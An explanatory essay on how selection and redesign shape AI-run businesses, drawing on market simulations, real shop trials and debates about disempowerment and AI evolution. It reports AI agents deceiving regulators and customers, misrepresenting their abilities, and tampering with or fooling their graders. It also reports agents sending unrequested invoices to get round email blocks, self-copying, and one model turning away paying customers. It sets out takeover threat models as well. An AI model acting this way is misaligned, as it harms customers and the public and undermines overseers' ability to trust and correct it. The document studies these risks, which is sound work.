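If a generation lasts ten years, about the time between generations of spin-offs in the semiconductor industry, the trait takes about 3,100 years to spread. If a generation lasts a week, it takes six years.

This is the best argument for expecting selection to matter more among AI-run organizations. But the six-year figure assumes an advantage of 3 per cent every week, which compounds to a factor of 4.65 a year. If the trait yields only 3 per cent more copies per decade, its advantage is about 0.006 per cent a week, and it still takes about 3,100 years to spread, even if copies are made weekly.

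Faster copying therefore speeds up selection only if slow copying was what held the better organizations back. Often something else limits their growth. Suppose every firm earns 20 per cent a year on its capital and spends all its earnings on new copies of itself, and a trait raises profits by 3 per cent, so that firms with it earn 20.6 per cent. The ratio of firms with the trait to firms without it grows by a factor of 1.206 / 1.2, or 1.005, a year. The trait takes about 1,840 years to spread, even if copying the staff is instant and free.

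Investors could make selection among organizations much faster by paying for a thousand copies of whichever firm looked best. The result would then depend on the investors' judgement.

### How exact do the copies have to be?

Copies can also lose the trait. Let $s$ be the trait's advantage per generation and $u$ the chance that a copy loses it. If organizations that lose the trait never regain it, a rare trait can spread only if

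$$(1+s)(1-u) > 1$$

With an advantage of 3 per cent, $u$ must be below 0.03 / 1.03, or about 2.9 per cent, for the trait to persist. Even then the trait does not take over completely, because some copies in each generation lose it. If each generation consists entirely of new copies, the trait's share settles at $1 - u(1+s)/s$.

| Chance that a copy loses the trait | Growth per generation relative to the rest, when the trait is rare | Share of the population in the long run |
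|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 2.9% | 97% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 66% |
| 2% | 0.9% | 31% |
| 3% | −0.1% | 0 |

A practice that people copy correctly nine times out of ten would need an advantage of more than 11 per cent per generation to spread. This is one reason selection among human firms can favour only fairly large advantages, unless people correct the copying mistakes.

Selection acts on what an organization does, so $u$ can be above zero for AI-run organizations even though computers copy files almost perfectly. Two shops with identical files may soon behave differently because their agents have met different customers and saved different notes. A developer may also replace the model that both shops rent. These changes count towards $u$ if they remove the trait.

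Still, files keep a trait far more reliably than departing employees do, and even small improvements in copying can matter. In the table, the trait disappears at an error rate of 3 per cent, but nearly every organization ends up with it at 0.1 per cent.

### Fewer differences to select among

Exact copying can also hinder selection by reducing variation among organizations. The selection term of the Price equation depends on how much a trait varies, so it is zero if all the organizations are the same, no matter how quickly they multiply.

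Once Intel's factories were identical, for example, nobody could find a better method by comparing them. Engineers proposed improvements, and Intel introduced them everywhere at once. The company did not use its Copy Exactly policy when developing new technology, because that work needed people to try different things.

Closures may not select strongly among a chain's outlets either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success* describes a study of nearly 2,500 outlets of an American office-services chain that opened between 1991 and 2001. Only 111 closed in that time. Even if those were the worst outlets, closing them amounts to less than 0.07 bits of selection.

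AI-run organizations may be alike because they use the same few models. Suppose ten thousand online shops run on three models, and the model determines how readily a shop misleads its customers. Selection can then act on only three versions of that trait. Picking one of the three supplies at most 1.6 bits of information, even with ten million shops. After that, selection on the trait stops until somebody releases or modifies a model. Instructions, notes and tools can vary much more, so selection would have more variation to act on there.

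Copies of one model also share its weaknesses. In an example from Imas and colleagues, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. A firm needs both skills, so they measure its competence by the harmonic mean of its staff's average scores at each task, which penalizes a low score on either. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of coders and writers has 5. An AI agent that scores 3 at both tasks is more competent than either person alone, but a thousand copies of it still have a competence of 3. A company could get some of the benefit of a mixed team by using different models. If it uses only one, a fraud that fools one copy will probably fool all of them.

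In a large enough market, there might be too few organizations for selection to work on. In this example, the best size for a firm is $1.75/(1-c) - 1$ workers, where $c$ is its members' coordination score. That gives 6 workers when $c$ is 0.75 and 34 when it is 0.95. If AI agents scored above 1, a bigger firm would always produce more per worker, and a single giant firm would take over. Patel thinks this is possible but not inevitable, because a very large firm's internal plans can stop matching what customers want.

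Organizations may also be hard to count. One Paperclip installation can run many companies, and AI agents can split, merge and make temporary copies of themselves. Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. Each A-corp would hold its own property and have to approve its legal acts with a secure digital certificate. Selection would then act on distinct units, since each A-corp would run out of money separately.

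### Redesign may be faster

AI-run organizations can also change themselves very quickly. While updating a website, two of Skyfall's agents kept passing a task back and forth because neither took responsibility for it, and one also lacked the access it needed. The system eventually rewrote its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disagreements. Selection would have fixed this only if businesses without the flaw had outcompeted those with it, which could have taken years.

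In the terms of the Price equation, this is adaptation. BCG expects that an automated firm's chief executive could change every agent's behaviour at once, which would also be adaptation. So would Patel's proposal that a central system should learn from all the copies. That proposal conflicts with the claim that such firms would evolve unusually fast, because the more the copies share what they learn, the less they differ, and selection among them has less effect.

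Redesign can also undo the effects of selection. If 5 per cent of the organizations with a useful trait drop it each week while rewriting their rules for other reasons, then $u$ is at least 5 per cent, and a trait with a 3 per cent advantage will disappear unless other organizations adopt it.

An organization can deliberately fix only the faults that it or its owner notices. Suppose an online shop has an unusually good way of setting prices, and its instructions also happen to make refunds hard to get. If people copy its whole folder of instructions because the shop is profitable, the refund policy spreads too, even if it does nothing for profits. Biologists call the genetic equivalent *hitchhiking*. In human firms, new managers would often change or forget one of the two practices, but exact copies keep both until somebody checks the refund policy.

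## What have experiments with AI-run businesses shown?

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, produced something similar to the invented example of the online shop whose refund policy spreads along with its prices. They put 20 AI agents in a simulated market for 25 rounds and gave them all the same arithmetic question each round, typically to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one result from the other. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a task.

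Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and a new one took its place. The experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation", and the new agent inherited only this rewritten prompt.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran two markets. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost an agent 500 units. In the token market, mistakes cost nothing, but an agent paid one unit for each token it wrote (a token is a piece of text about as long as a short word). The agents did not know their market's rule or their own balance, got no feedback and remembered nothing between rounds, so none could adapt to the market.

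The pressure was strong in both markets. An agent in the accuracy market had to get 80 per cent of its answers right to break even, and at the start the average agent got 37 per cent right and lost 215 units a round. In the token market the average agent began by writing 309 tokens per answer, so it lost 209 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in its fifth. These are the averages over ten runs of each condition:

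| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No market | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Each market favoured the behaviour it rewarded, but accuracy also collapsed in the token market, where wrong answers earned as much as right ones.

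### What happens without a market

The bottom row of the table shows the *neutral condition*, in which the agents answered the same questions but earned and paid nothing. Each round, the experimenters removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of others, also chosen at random.

The neutral condition matters because a population of prompts can change without selection. If the model tends to add advice such as "work carefully" whenever it rewrites a prompt, accuracy will rise after enough rewrites, whichever agents survive. In the Price equation, that rise belongs to the second term, along with copying errors, and the neutral condition shows roughly how large that term is.

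Accuracy may tend to rise substantially even without selection. It rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, a result that was statistically significant by the usual test, but not after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons they made. Ten runs are probably too few to settle whether the rise is real. If it is, selection explains only part of the gain in the accuracy market, which ended 27 points above the neutral condition. That comparison probably understates the effect of selection, though, because the neutral condition had more than twice as many rewrites. In the token market, accuracy ended 57 points below the neutral condition, so selection there must have worked against any tendency for accuracy to rise.

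An earlier experiment lacked such a comparison. In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had AI agents play a game in which players decide how much to give one another. The best half of the agents survived each of ten generations, and new agents formed their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those that ran on GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they therefore could not tell whether selection caused these changes or whether each model drifted in its own direction whenever it wrote a new strategy.

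### Why accuracy fell

Across the 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between accuracy and the number of tokens was 0.82, and nearly as strong in the neutral condition. The two were correlated because the experimenters had turned off the model's separate reasoning mode, so it had to write out the steps of a long multiplication or guess. Prompts that made agents write less therefore made them worse at arithmetic. In the last rounds of the token market, prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator", while those in the accuracy market included instructions to double-check calculations.

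Biologists call features that change together for such a reason *correlated traits*. They are harder to deal with than the shop's refund policy, which somebody could delete without changing the pricing method. Removing the wrong answers from the token market would have meant giving up some of the savings, at least with this model and this task.

The experiment also bears on Yudkowsky's argument about how little selection can design. Choosing each parent from the best five of 20 agents supplies at most two bits of selection per copy, and the accuracy market made only 18 or 19 replacements in a typical run, fewer than its 20 agents. That was enough because the model already wrote sensible variants, and a single instruction to show the working can change accuracy a great deal. Selection chose among ready-made options, as it did with the bakeries that gave bread away.

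Selection also used up the original variety quickly. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral condition, where an average of nearly seven founding lines survived. New differences continued to come only from the rewriting.

The experiment was limited, mostly by design. It used one model and one kind of task, and Pilgrim and colleagues had adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot. The agents did not trade, talk or set prices. They had no customers who could go elsewhere after a wrong answer, which is why the token market could end up with agents that were wrong nine times out of ten. Real customers often check answers, though Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in some fields they cannot or do not. Each agent was a single AI system with a paragraph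 of instructions, and there was no organization whose structure could vary or survive. The experiment shows that selection on inherited instructions can work quickly in a market built for it, but not how often real markets meet those conditions.

### Teams that behave worse than their members

Even without selection among organizations, an AI-run organization can also act against what its members would do alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave 12 tasks to single AI agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. Ten were requests to a consultancy, each based on conduct that had led a US federal agency to act against a company. The other two were software projects in which the most profitable solution did harm. One was to build a news recommender from data in which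 false stories tended to get more views.

The consultancy teams had managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another and produced a joint proposal. An AI judge scored each proposal for business value and for how well it followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Across the 12 tasks, the teams scored higher on business value on average and lower on ethics. Human raters who scored 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them found the same gap in ethics, although their scores agreed with the judge's only moderately.

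One request came from a regional bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report that the single agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, declined to target the most profitable borrowers because that would be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. It scored 0.1 out of 1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. The team of agents suggested finding customers in poor postcodes and offering them 18-month loans that would refinance automatically, with a compliance plan to keep regulators from looking too closely. It scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics.

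Refusals explain some of the gap, since single agents refused more often and a refusal counts as perfectly ethical. When Shen and colleagues left refusals out, the gap shrank by about 22 per cent. The rest seems to come from how the teams divided the work. One agent was assigned to project revenue, for example, but none was assigned to judge whether the whole plan was acceptable. When some agents objected, others ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations, so the objections never reached the final proposal. In the software tasks, the project manager split the work into pieces, and no agent kept track of the harm the finished system would do.

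Nobody closed, expanded or copied an organization in these tasks. The division of labour was enough to change conduct, much as it can in a company of decent people. If clients chose consultancies by business score alone, they would choose the teams, which had lower ethics scores. No experiment has yet put these teams in a market like the one Pilgrim and colleagues built.

The size of the gap depended more on the model than on how the team was organized. The gap was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. It was also smaller with models from other developers, which followed Claude's principles less closely to begin with. Changing who could email whom made little difference, and adding simple reviews did not close the gap.

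Agents can also change their conduct by rewriting their own instructions. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Ying and others in which agents competed for contracts and revised their prompts after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result. Here this counts as adaptation because the same agents changed their behavior.

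### Real shops

Several companies have put AI agents in charge of real businesses. The best-known trial began as a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, run by a version of Claude with the help of Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in such roles. The shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked Claude into selling metal cubes below cost. By December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), loss-making weeks had largely stopped and the shop had branches in New York and London.

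The shop improved because people redesigned it. Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to newer models, let the agent see what it had paid for each item, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic concluded that it had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy. Adding a second agent as chief executive worked less well. The chief executive cut discounts by about 80 per cent but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, so it shared the shopkeeper's weaknesses. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions until an employee told them a 1958 law forbids such contracts. People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves.

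By the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Within a year it had moved on to stores and cafés, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. One store, Andon Market in San Francisco, opened with $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. Its AI manager, Luna, hired staff but muddled their schedules and placed large unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna expected to be profitable in three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's account that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

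Luna does not have full control of the store's staff. When it recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, people reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). The store loses money, but Andon Labs presumably gets research and publicity from it. In the model of Gimeno and colleagues, those benefits would lower the performance Andon Labs requires to keep the store open, so the store's survival is weak evidence of how well Luna runs it.

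### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

On 30 November 2026 Andon Labs launched a larger trial, with 15 online businesses that AI models had thought up. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the results. Three of the strongest available models each ran five businesses. Each business started with $1,000, a bank account, a way to take payments and a web browser, and all 15 lost money.

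| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra ranked highest because it did the least, spending only $65 per business on advertising, refusing to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and turning away paying customers. Fable sold steadily but spent more on advertising than it took in. Its highest-revenue business, which printed funeral programmes within a day, took in $338 but lost $503, the worst result among the Fable businesses listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

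An investor who copied the model with the smallest losses would have copied the one that sold nothing. Three days are too short to tell whether that would have been wise. The other models might have gone on losing money, or Fable's advertising might have become profitable once it had learned which customers to target. Alchian's point that survivors need only beat their actual competitors applies here in an odd way, because among businesses that all lose money, the one that hardly trades lasts longest.

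The models also behaved differently in the trial. Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable refused to. The 15 businesses therefore probably had only about three versions of such habits among them.

In an earlier trial with fewer rules, the agents behaved worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours, with an instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. An agent running on Qwen 3.8 offered to audit people's software until its email providers blocked it for sending too much. To get around this, it used the payment company Stripe to email invoices, billing strangers $12,350 for audits they had not ordered. Another agent, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 addresses of job seekers and sent them so many offers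 that one complained in public. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and voided the invoices before anyone had paid, so it is unclear whether the invoicing tactic would have made money.

An agent created the false invoices while looking for a way round an obstacle, and selection played no part. Most of the other agents avoided trouble by doing little, and one slept for more than 40 hours.

### Skyfall's three companies

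The most encouraging results come from businesses that already had customers. Skyfall AI bought three small digital businesses and runs them with a network of agents called Steve. In November 2026 Stanciuc reported that monthly revenue had risen by 127.7 per cent at one, was still 3 per cent below its level at purchase at another, and that the third was too new to judge. Skyfall AI says that revenue at the second business has stabilized after falling for five years, and that the business is attracting new customers again.

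The human owner can, for example, let Steve give refunds of up to $30 but require approval for anything larger. Depending on the rules, the software acts with or without notifying the owner, asks for permission, or refuses.

These figures are hard to interpret. Skyfall chose the businesses and reported the results itself, and it reported two of the results after little more than two months. It gave revenue but not profit, and there is no similar human-run business for comparison. A firm neglected for years may improve under any attentive owner. Still, these agents kept two trading businesses going, which none of the seven agents in the Bottleneck trial came close to doing.

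### How far this is from selection

There seems to be no public count of AI-run firms or record of how many survive. The real trials described above cover a little over thirty businesses, and 22 of those were tests that the experimenters had planned in advance to end after three days. These trials provide almost no data for estimating a hazard rate.

The operators also protected the businesses from bankruptcy. Computing for the seven Bottleneck agents cost about $2,800, or $400 each, more than the $300 each agent started with. If the agents had paid for their own computing, the average one would have run out of money in about two days. The loss figures for Andon Labs' trial of 15 businesses also exclude computing costs. A business can do badly without closing as long as a backer pays its largest bill, like the Japanese firms whose banks kept lending.

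Selection through copying is just as far off. AI agents can already found a business in days, but copying a business costs money, and none of Andon Labs' 15 businesses made a profit that could pay for it. Skyfall plans to spend $2 million on five more startups, but its managers made that decision, and the startups will bring their own products and customers instead of copying those of the most successful business.

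Nearly all the improvement so far is therefore adaptation. People replaced the model or the procedures, or the agents rewrote their own instructions. Skyfall's system tests several versions of a customer email and adopts the best. This is selection among emails inside one business, for a goal its owner set. Pilgrim and colleagues think their experiment resembles what companies do when they try different prompts, drop those that do badly and copy the rest. That practice is probably the closest thing to a population under selection in 2026, but its members are prompts, and people decide which to keep.

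In September 2026 Andon Labs announced that it was opening its platform to others. If many outsiders start businesses there and pay their own bills, the platform's records could show which businesses close, which their owners copy, and whether the copies keep the originals' habits.

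## Would selection among AI-run organizations serve people or harm them?

Selection has hardly acted on the AI-run businesses of 2026, so arguments about what it would favour concern a future in which such businesses are common, cover their own costs and multiply when they do well. Some writers expect that future to go badly for people even if no AI system aims to harm anyone.

### The production web

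In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) tells a story about software that advises managers and turns out to do most of their job. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, and switch to digital currencies because human banks are too slow. People get cheap goods, so nobody can prove harm in court, and company boards can't tell whether the companies still serve anyone. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

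Critch tells three versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. In the third, banks automate themselves, and countries loosen their rules to keep the companies' business. Critch calls such a process *agent-agnostic* because it continues no matter who carries out each step, much as a group walking to a restaurant keeps going when one person wanders off.

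As an argument, the story has five steps:

1. Companies that let AI systems decide are faster and cheaper than companies that wait for people.
2. The other companies automate too, or lose their business.
3. Automated companies buy from and sell to one another, and need people less.
4. People cannot redirect or close the companies, because they depend on what the companies make.
5. The companies' growth uses up things that people need to live.

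The second step combines adaptation with selection, and the result is the same whatever the mix of the two. This step is also the easiest to believe, since Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. The later steps need more support.

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and others offered some for the third and fourth, in their work on what they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that governments and companies have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. A state that lives on taxes from automated companies has less reason to please its citizens, and nobody can strike at a company that has no workers. Meyer and Zucker's failing factories stayed open because workers and towns had the power to defend them, but an AI-run factory would have no workers to defend it. Many states look after pensioners who will never work again, though,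 so the need for labour can't be the only thing that makes institutions serve people, and votes and property also matter.

Ownership is the main reason to doubt the third step. In *Ascended Economy?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines a battery maker that replaces its inventor, staff and chief executive with software and ends up selling only to other automated companies. He argues that because people paid for the first companies, even a company owned by other companies should ultimately belong to people. A steel company and a mining-robot company that sold only to each other could grow forever without serving anyone, but nobody would have a reason to set them up. Alexander does see a danger that errors would accumulate along the chain of ownership. If each company passed on 99 per cent of what its owner wanted, a chain of a hundred would pass on about 37 per cent.

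The fifth step does not follow from selection alone. Like the bakeries that give bread away, companies that spend some of their income on people can lose market share in a growing economy and still do as much for people as before. People lose only if companies compete with them for something scarce, such as land or water, and can take it. Critch's conclusion therefore depends on whether people keep their property and the means to defend it.

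### Wolves and dogs

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour, and that it may come to dominate AI development because competition weakens the safety measures people try to impose. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same work, argues that AI systems meet the basic conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction.

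Here, a behaviour is "selfish" if its effect is to give AI systems more influence at people's expense. An AI manager that lays off thousands of workers could count as selfish even if it saw nothing wrong with doing so.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection, but point out that dogs meet them too. Breeders decided which dogs had puppies and often killed those that attacked people, so many breeds became meek and obedient. Selection produces selfish animals when nobody chooses which of them reproduce, but people choose which AI systems to train, release and copy. Boudry and Friederich therefore think that domestication is the better comparison, and that an AI system would become selfish in this way only if it "went feral" and began to copy itself without human supervision.

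They add that a domesticated animal isn't necessarily safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs. Human control of copying also doesn't guarantee the results people want. Pilgrim and colleagues set every rule of their token market and still ended up with agents that were wrong nine times out of ten.

Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can produce results that nobody intended, but argue that it has often made dangerous technology safer. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements helped bankrupt it. Critics of nuclear power predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards, yet nuclear power is now among the safest sources of energy. Customers, regulators and courts made safety profitable in these industries.

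The comparison with airlines works best where the customer is the person at risk. A nervous passenger can book with another airline, but a poor borrower can't choose which consultancy advises the bank. If banks preferred advice like that of the AI teams in Shen and colleagues' experiment, only courts and regulators could counter that preference.

Customers can also select for traits that harm them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that people select AI systems for usefulness, and infers that these systems will tend to flatter their users. This flattery could confirm users' unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions.

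### How close is wild selection?

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in April 2026. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. This is close to the difference between domesticated and feral animals. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but he wrote to the journal that the three researchers had overstated how near it was.

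Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that breeding can go wrong too, because testers see only how a complex AI system behaves and may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They granted that evolution had not produced these abilities, but thought the abilities could let uncontrolled evolution begin. Because the stakes were so high, they wanted regulation before the danger was certain.

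In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replied that precaution can cause harm. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although Covid caused far more of them. He also denied that language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring if they fool birds, but a language model's future spread does not depend on whether it fools users.

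That argument is good for a chatbot but weaker for an AI-run business. A business that misleads its customers without being caught earns more money. If its owner copies whichever business earns most, or if it pays for its own copies, its spread depends on the deception. Boudry's conclusion therefore holds only if the people choosing which businesses to copy can see how those businesses behave. An owner who opens forty more branches of a profitable shop without reading its customer emails does not select its traits the way a breeder does.

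The two sides are closer on policy. Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone works out how to measure it.

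### Why helping people might pay

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, offer a reason why selection might favour AI systems that help people even if nobody controls copying. In their model, helping takes resources that a copy could have used to multiply. General benefits, such as a healthier or richer public, do not make up for this, because unhelpful copies get them too.

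But copies of the same AI system share software, data centres and power supplies, so they can all fail together and may need people to restart them. If people restart only the copies that helped them, a family of copies does better when it includes some helpers.

Suppose such a failure happens in one generation out of 20, and helping reduces a copy's growth by 10 per cent in the other 19. Suppose also that people restart every helper and nothing else. The table compares four families with one that neither helps nor fails.

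| Share of copies that help | Relative size after 19 normal generations | Share that people restart after the failure | Relative size after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 62% | 25% | 15% |
| 50% | 38% | 50% | 19% |
| 100% | 14% | 100% | 14% |

The family in which half the copies help ends up largest. Helping is like insurance, which loses money in most years but is still worth buying. Selection favors this family without any copy having to understand why, because families with too few or too many helpers end up smaller.

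People make mistakes, however, and some copies may be able to restart themselves. Lo and Zhao's formula for the share of helpers that selection favours is

$$f = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{(1-s)+h}{2s-1}$$

- $p$ is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, here 0.05.
- $c$ is the cost of helping, here 0.10.
- $s$ is people's accuracy. They restart a helper with probability $s$ and an unhelpful copy with probability $1-s$. At $s$ = 0.5 they choose blindly, and helping never pays.
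- $h$ is the copies' ability to recover without people, as a fraction of the recovery that people can provide.

If $f$ is below 0, no copies help. With perfect accuracy and no self-recovery, $f$ is 50 per cent, as in the table. It falls to 45 per cent if people are right 95 per cent of the time, and to 24 per cent if the copies also have a self-recovery of 0.2.

The formula implies two thresholds. Helping survives only if people's accuracy is above the first and the copies' self-recovery is below the second:

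$$s_{\min} = \frac{(1-p)\,c\,(1+h)+p}{(1-p)\,c+2p} \qquad\qquad h_{\max} = \frac{(2s-1)\,p}{(1-p)\,c}-(1-s)$$

In the example, helping lasts only if people are right more than 74 per cent of the time, even when the copies depend on them completely. Even if people never make a mistake, helping disappears once self-recovery reaches 0.53. If failures come only once in 50 generations, people must be right more than 86 per cent of the time, and helping disappears once self-recovery reaches 0.20.

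Lo and Zhao did not model organizations. The nearest equivalent is perhaps a chain of AI-run shops that rent the same AI model, since a software fault could close them all on the same day. But the insurance works only if some shops help while others do not, and shops that run on one AI model may all behave alike. In a version of Lo and Zhao's model where every copy in a family does the same thing in any one generation, selection favours either all copies helping or none. With 95 per cent accuracy, the limit on self-recovery then drops from 0.42 to 0.09.

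### How the two conditions can fail

Selection itself can erode both conditions. A chain of shops could spend its money on backup servers instead of helping people. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection switches abruptly from favouring help to favouring backups once a pound spent on backups buys more recovery than a pound spent on helping. The same shift can happen without any investment in backups if the number of copies keeps growing but the number of engineers who can restart them does not. Each copy then gets less help from people, so its own limited ability to recover matters more.

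People may also stop choosing carefully. Checking which AI systems have helped takes effort, while the benefits go partly to those who never check. Lo and Zhao find that careful people die out if the benefits are entirely shared. If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, they last only when enough of them exist at the start. This part of the model depends on slow differences in human population growth, which seem a poor guide to how customers and lenders behave. But lenders have chosen badly for other reasons, as when Japanese banks kept insolvent firms going.

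Even if some copies go on helping, there may be too few to sustain the human population. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of plausible values, assuming that copies could not recover without people. Selection favoured some helping in 7.9 per cent of these combinations and enough to sustain the population in 2.4 per cent. These figures are not forecasts, since nobody knows the real values, but they show that many conditions must hold at once for selection to favour enough helping.

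Ordinary payment looks more promising than rescue. If people also reward copies for helping in normal times, every copy should help once the reward, adjusted for mistakes about who helped, covers the cost. If people identify helpers with 90 per cent accuracy, a reward worth 12.5 per cent of a copy's usual earnings covers a 10 per cent cost. When Lo and Zhao added a reward of 20 per cent to their random draws, the share of draws with enough helping rose from 2.4 to 36 per cent. Airlines earn money from safety in roughly the same way. This again requires customers who can tell which copies have helped.

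Punishment is harder to get right. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, inspectors misjudge one copy in ten, and a copy can give up 15 per cent of its growth to fake helpfulness. If failing an inspection cuts a copy's growth by 30 per cent, honest helpers grow fastest. If it cuts growth by 90 per cent, fakers grow fastest, because an honest helper that the inspectors misjudge loses nearly all its growth. AI systems already try to fool their assessors. In a 2026 OpenAI test that Lo and Zhao cite, many of about 1,200 agents worked on understanding, deceiving or tampering with the system that graded them.

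### Who owns a company with no people in it?

The law affects how well an AI-run organization can recover without people. A shop that owns nothing stops when its human owner stops paying for its computing, but one with its own savings could pay for the computing itself.

No country treats an AI system as a legal person, but a company is one, and software can control a company. Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, quotes the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who argues that an algorithm that controls a company can exercise the company's rights to own property, make contracts and hire lawyers. Delaware requires the directors of corporations to be human, but this rule does not cover limited liability companies, which need not have directors.

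It is less clear whether a company can exist without any human members. Under a model law that several American states have adopted, a limited liability company dissolves after 90 days in a row without a member. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has suggested that two companies could get around such rules by owning each other, so that each has a member but no person owns either. No court seems to have ruled on this.

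A court can dissolve a company that breaks the law, but the software running it may carry on under another name. LoPucki thinks it "virtually impossible for any government to regulate algorithmic control" of companies, because American states compete for registrations and a company can easily move. Delaware gets about a quarter of its budget from registering companies. Alexander imagined a ride-hailing program that takes payment in Bitcoin and offers a fee to anyone who runs it. The police could arrest the programmer, but to stop the service they would have to arrest every driver and passenger. Most businesses would be easier to stop, since they need a bank account, and banks generally have to find out who owns a business customer.

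Davis proposes that company law require owners and directors to be publicly identifiable people. A court would then have somebody to hold responsible, and somebody would have to approve each copy, though the rule wouldn't make the owners careful. It would have to cover companies registered elsewhere too, or companies could avoid it by registering in one lenient state.
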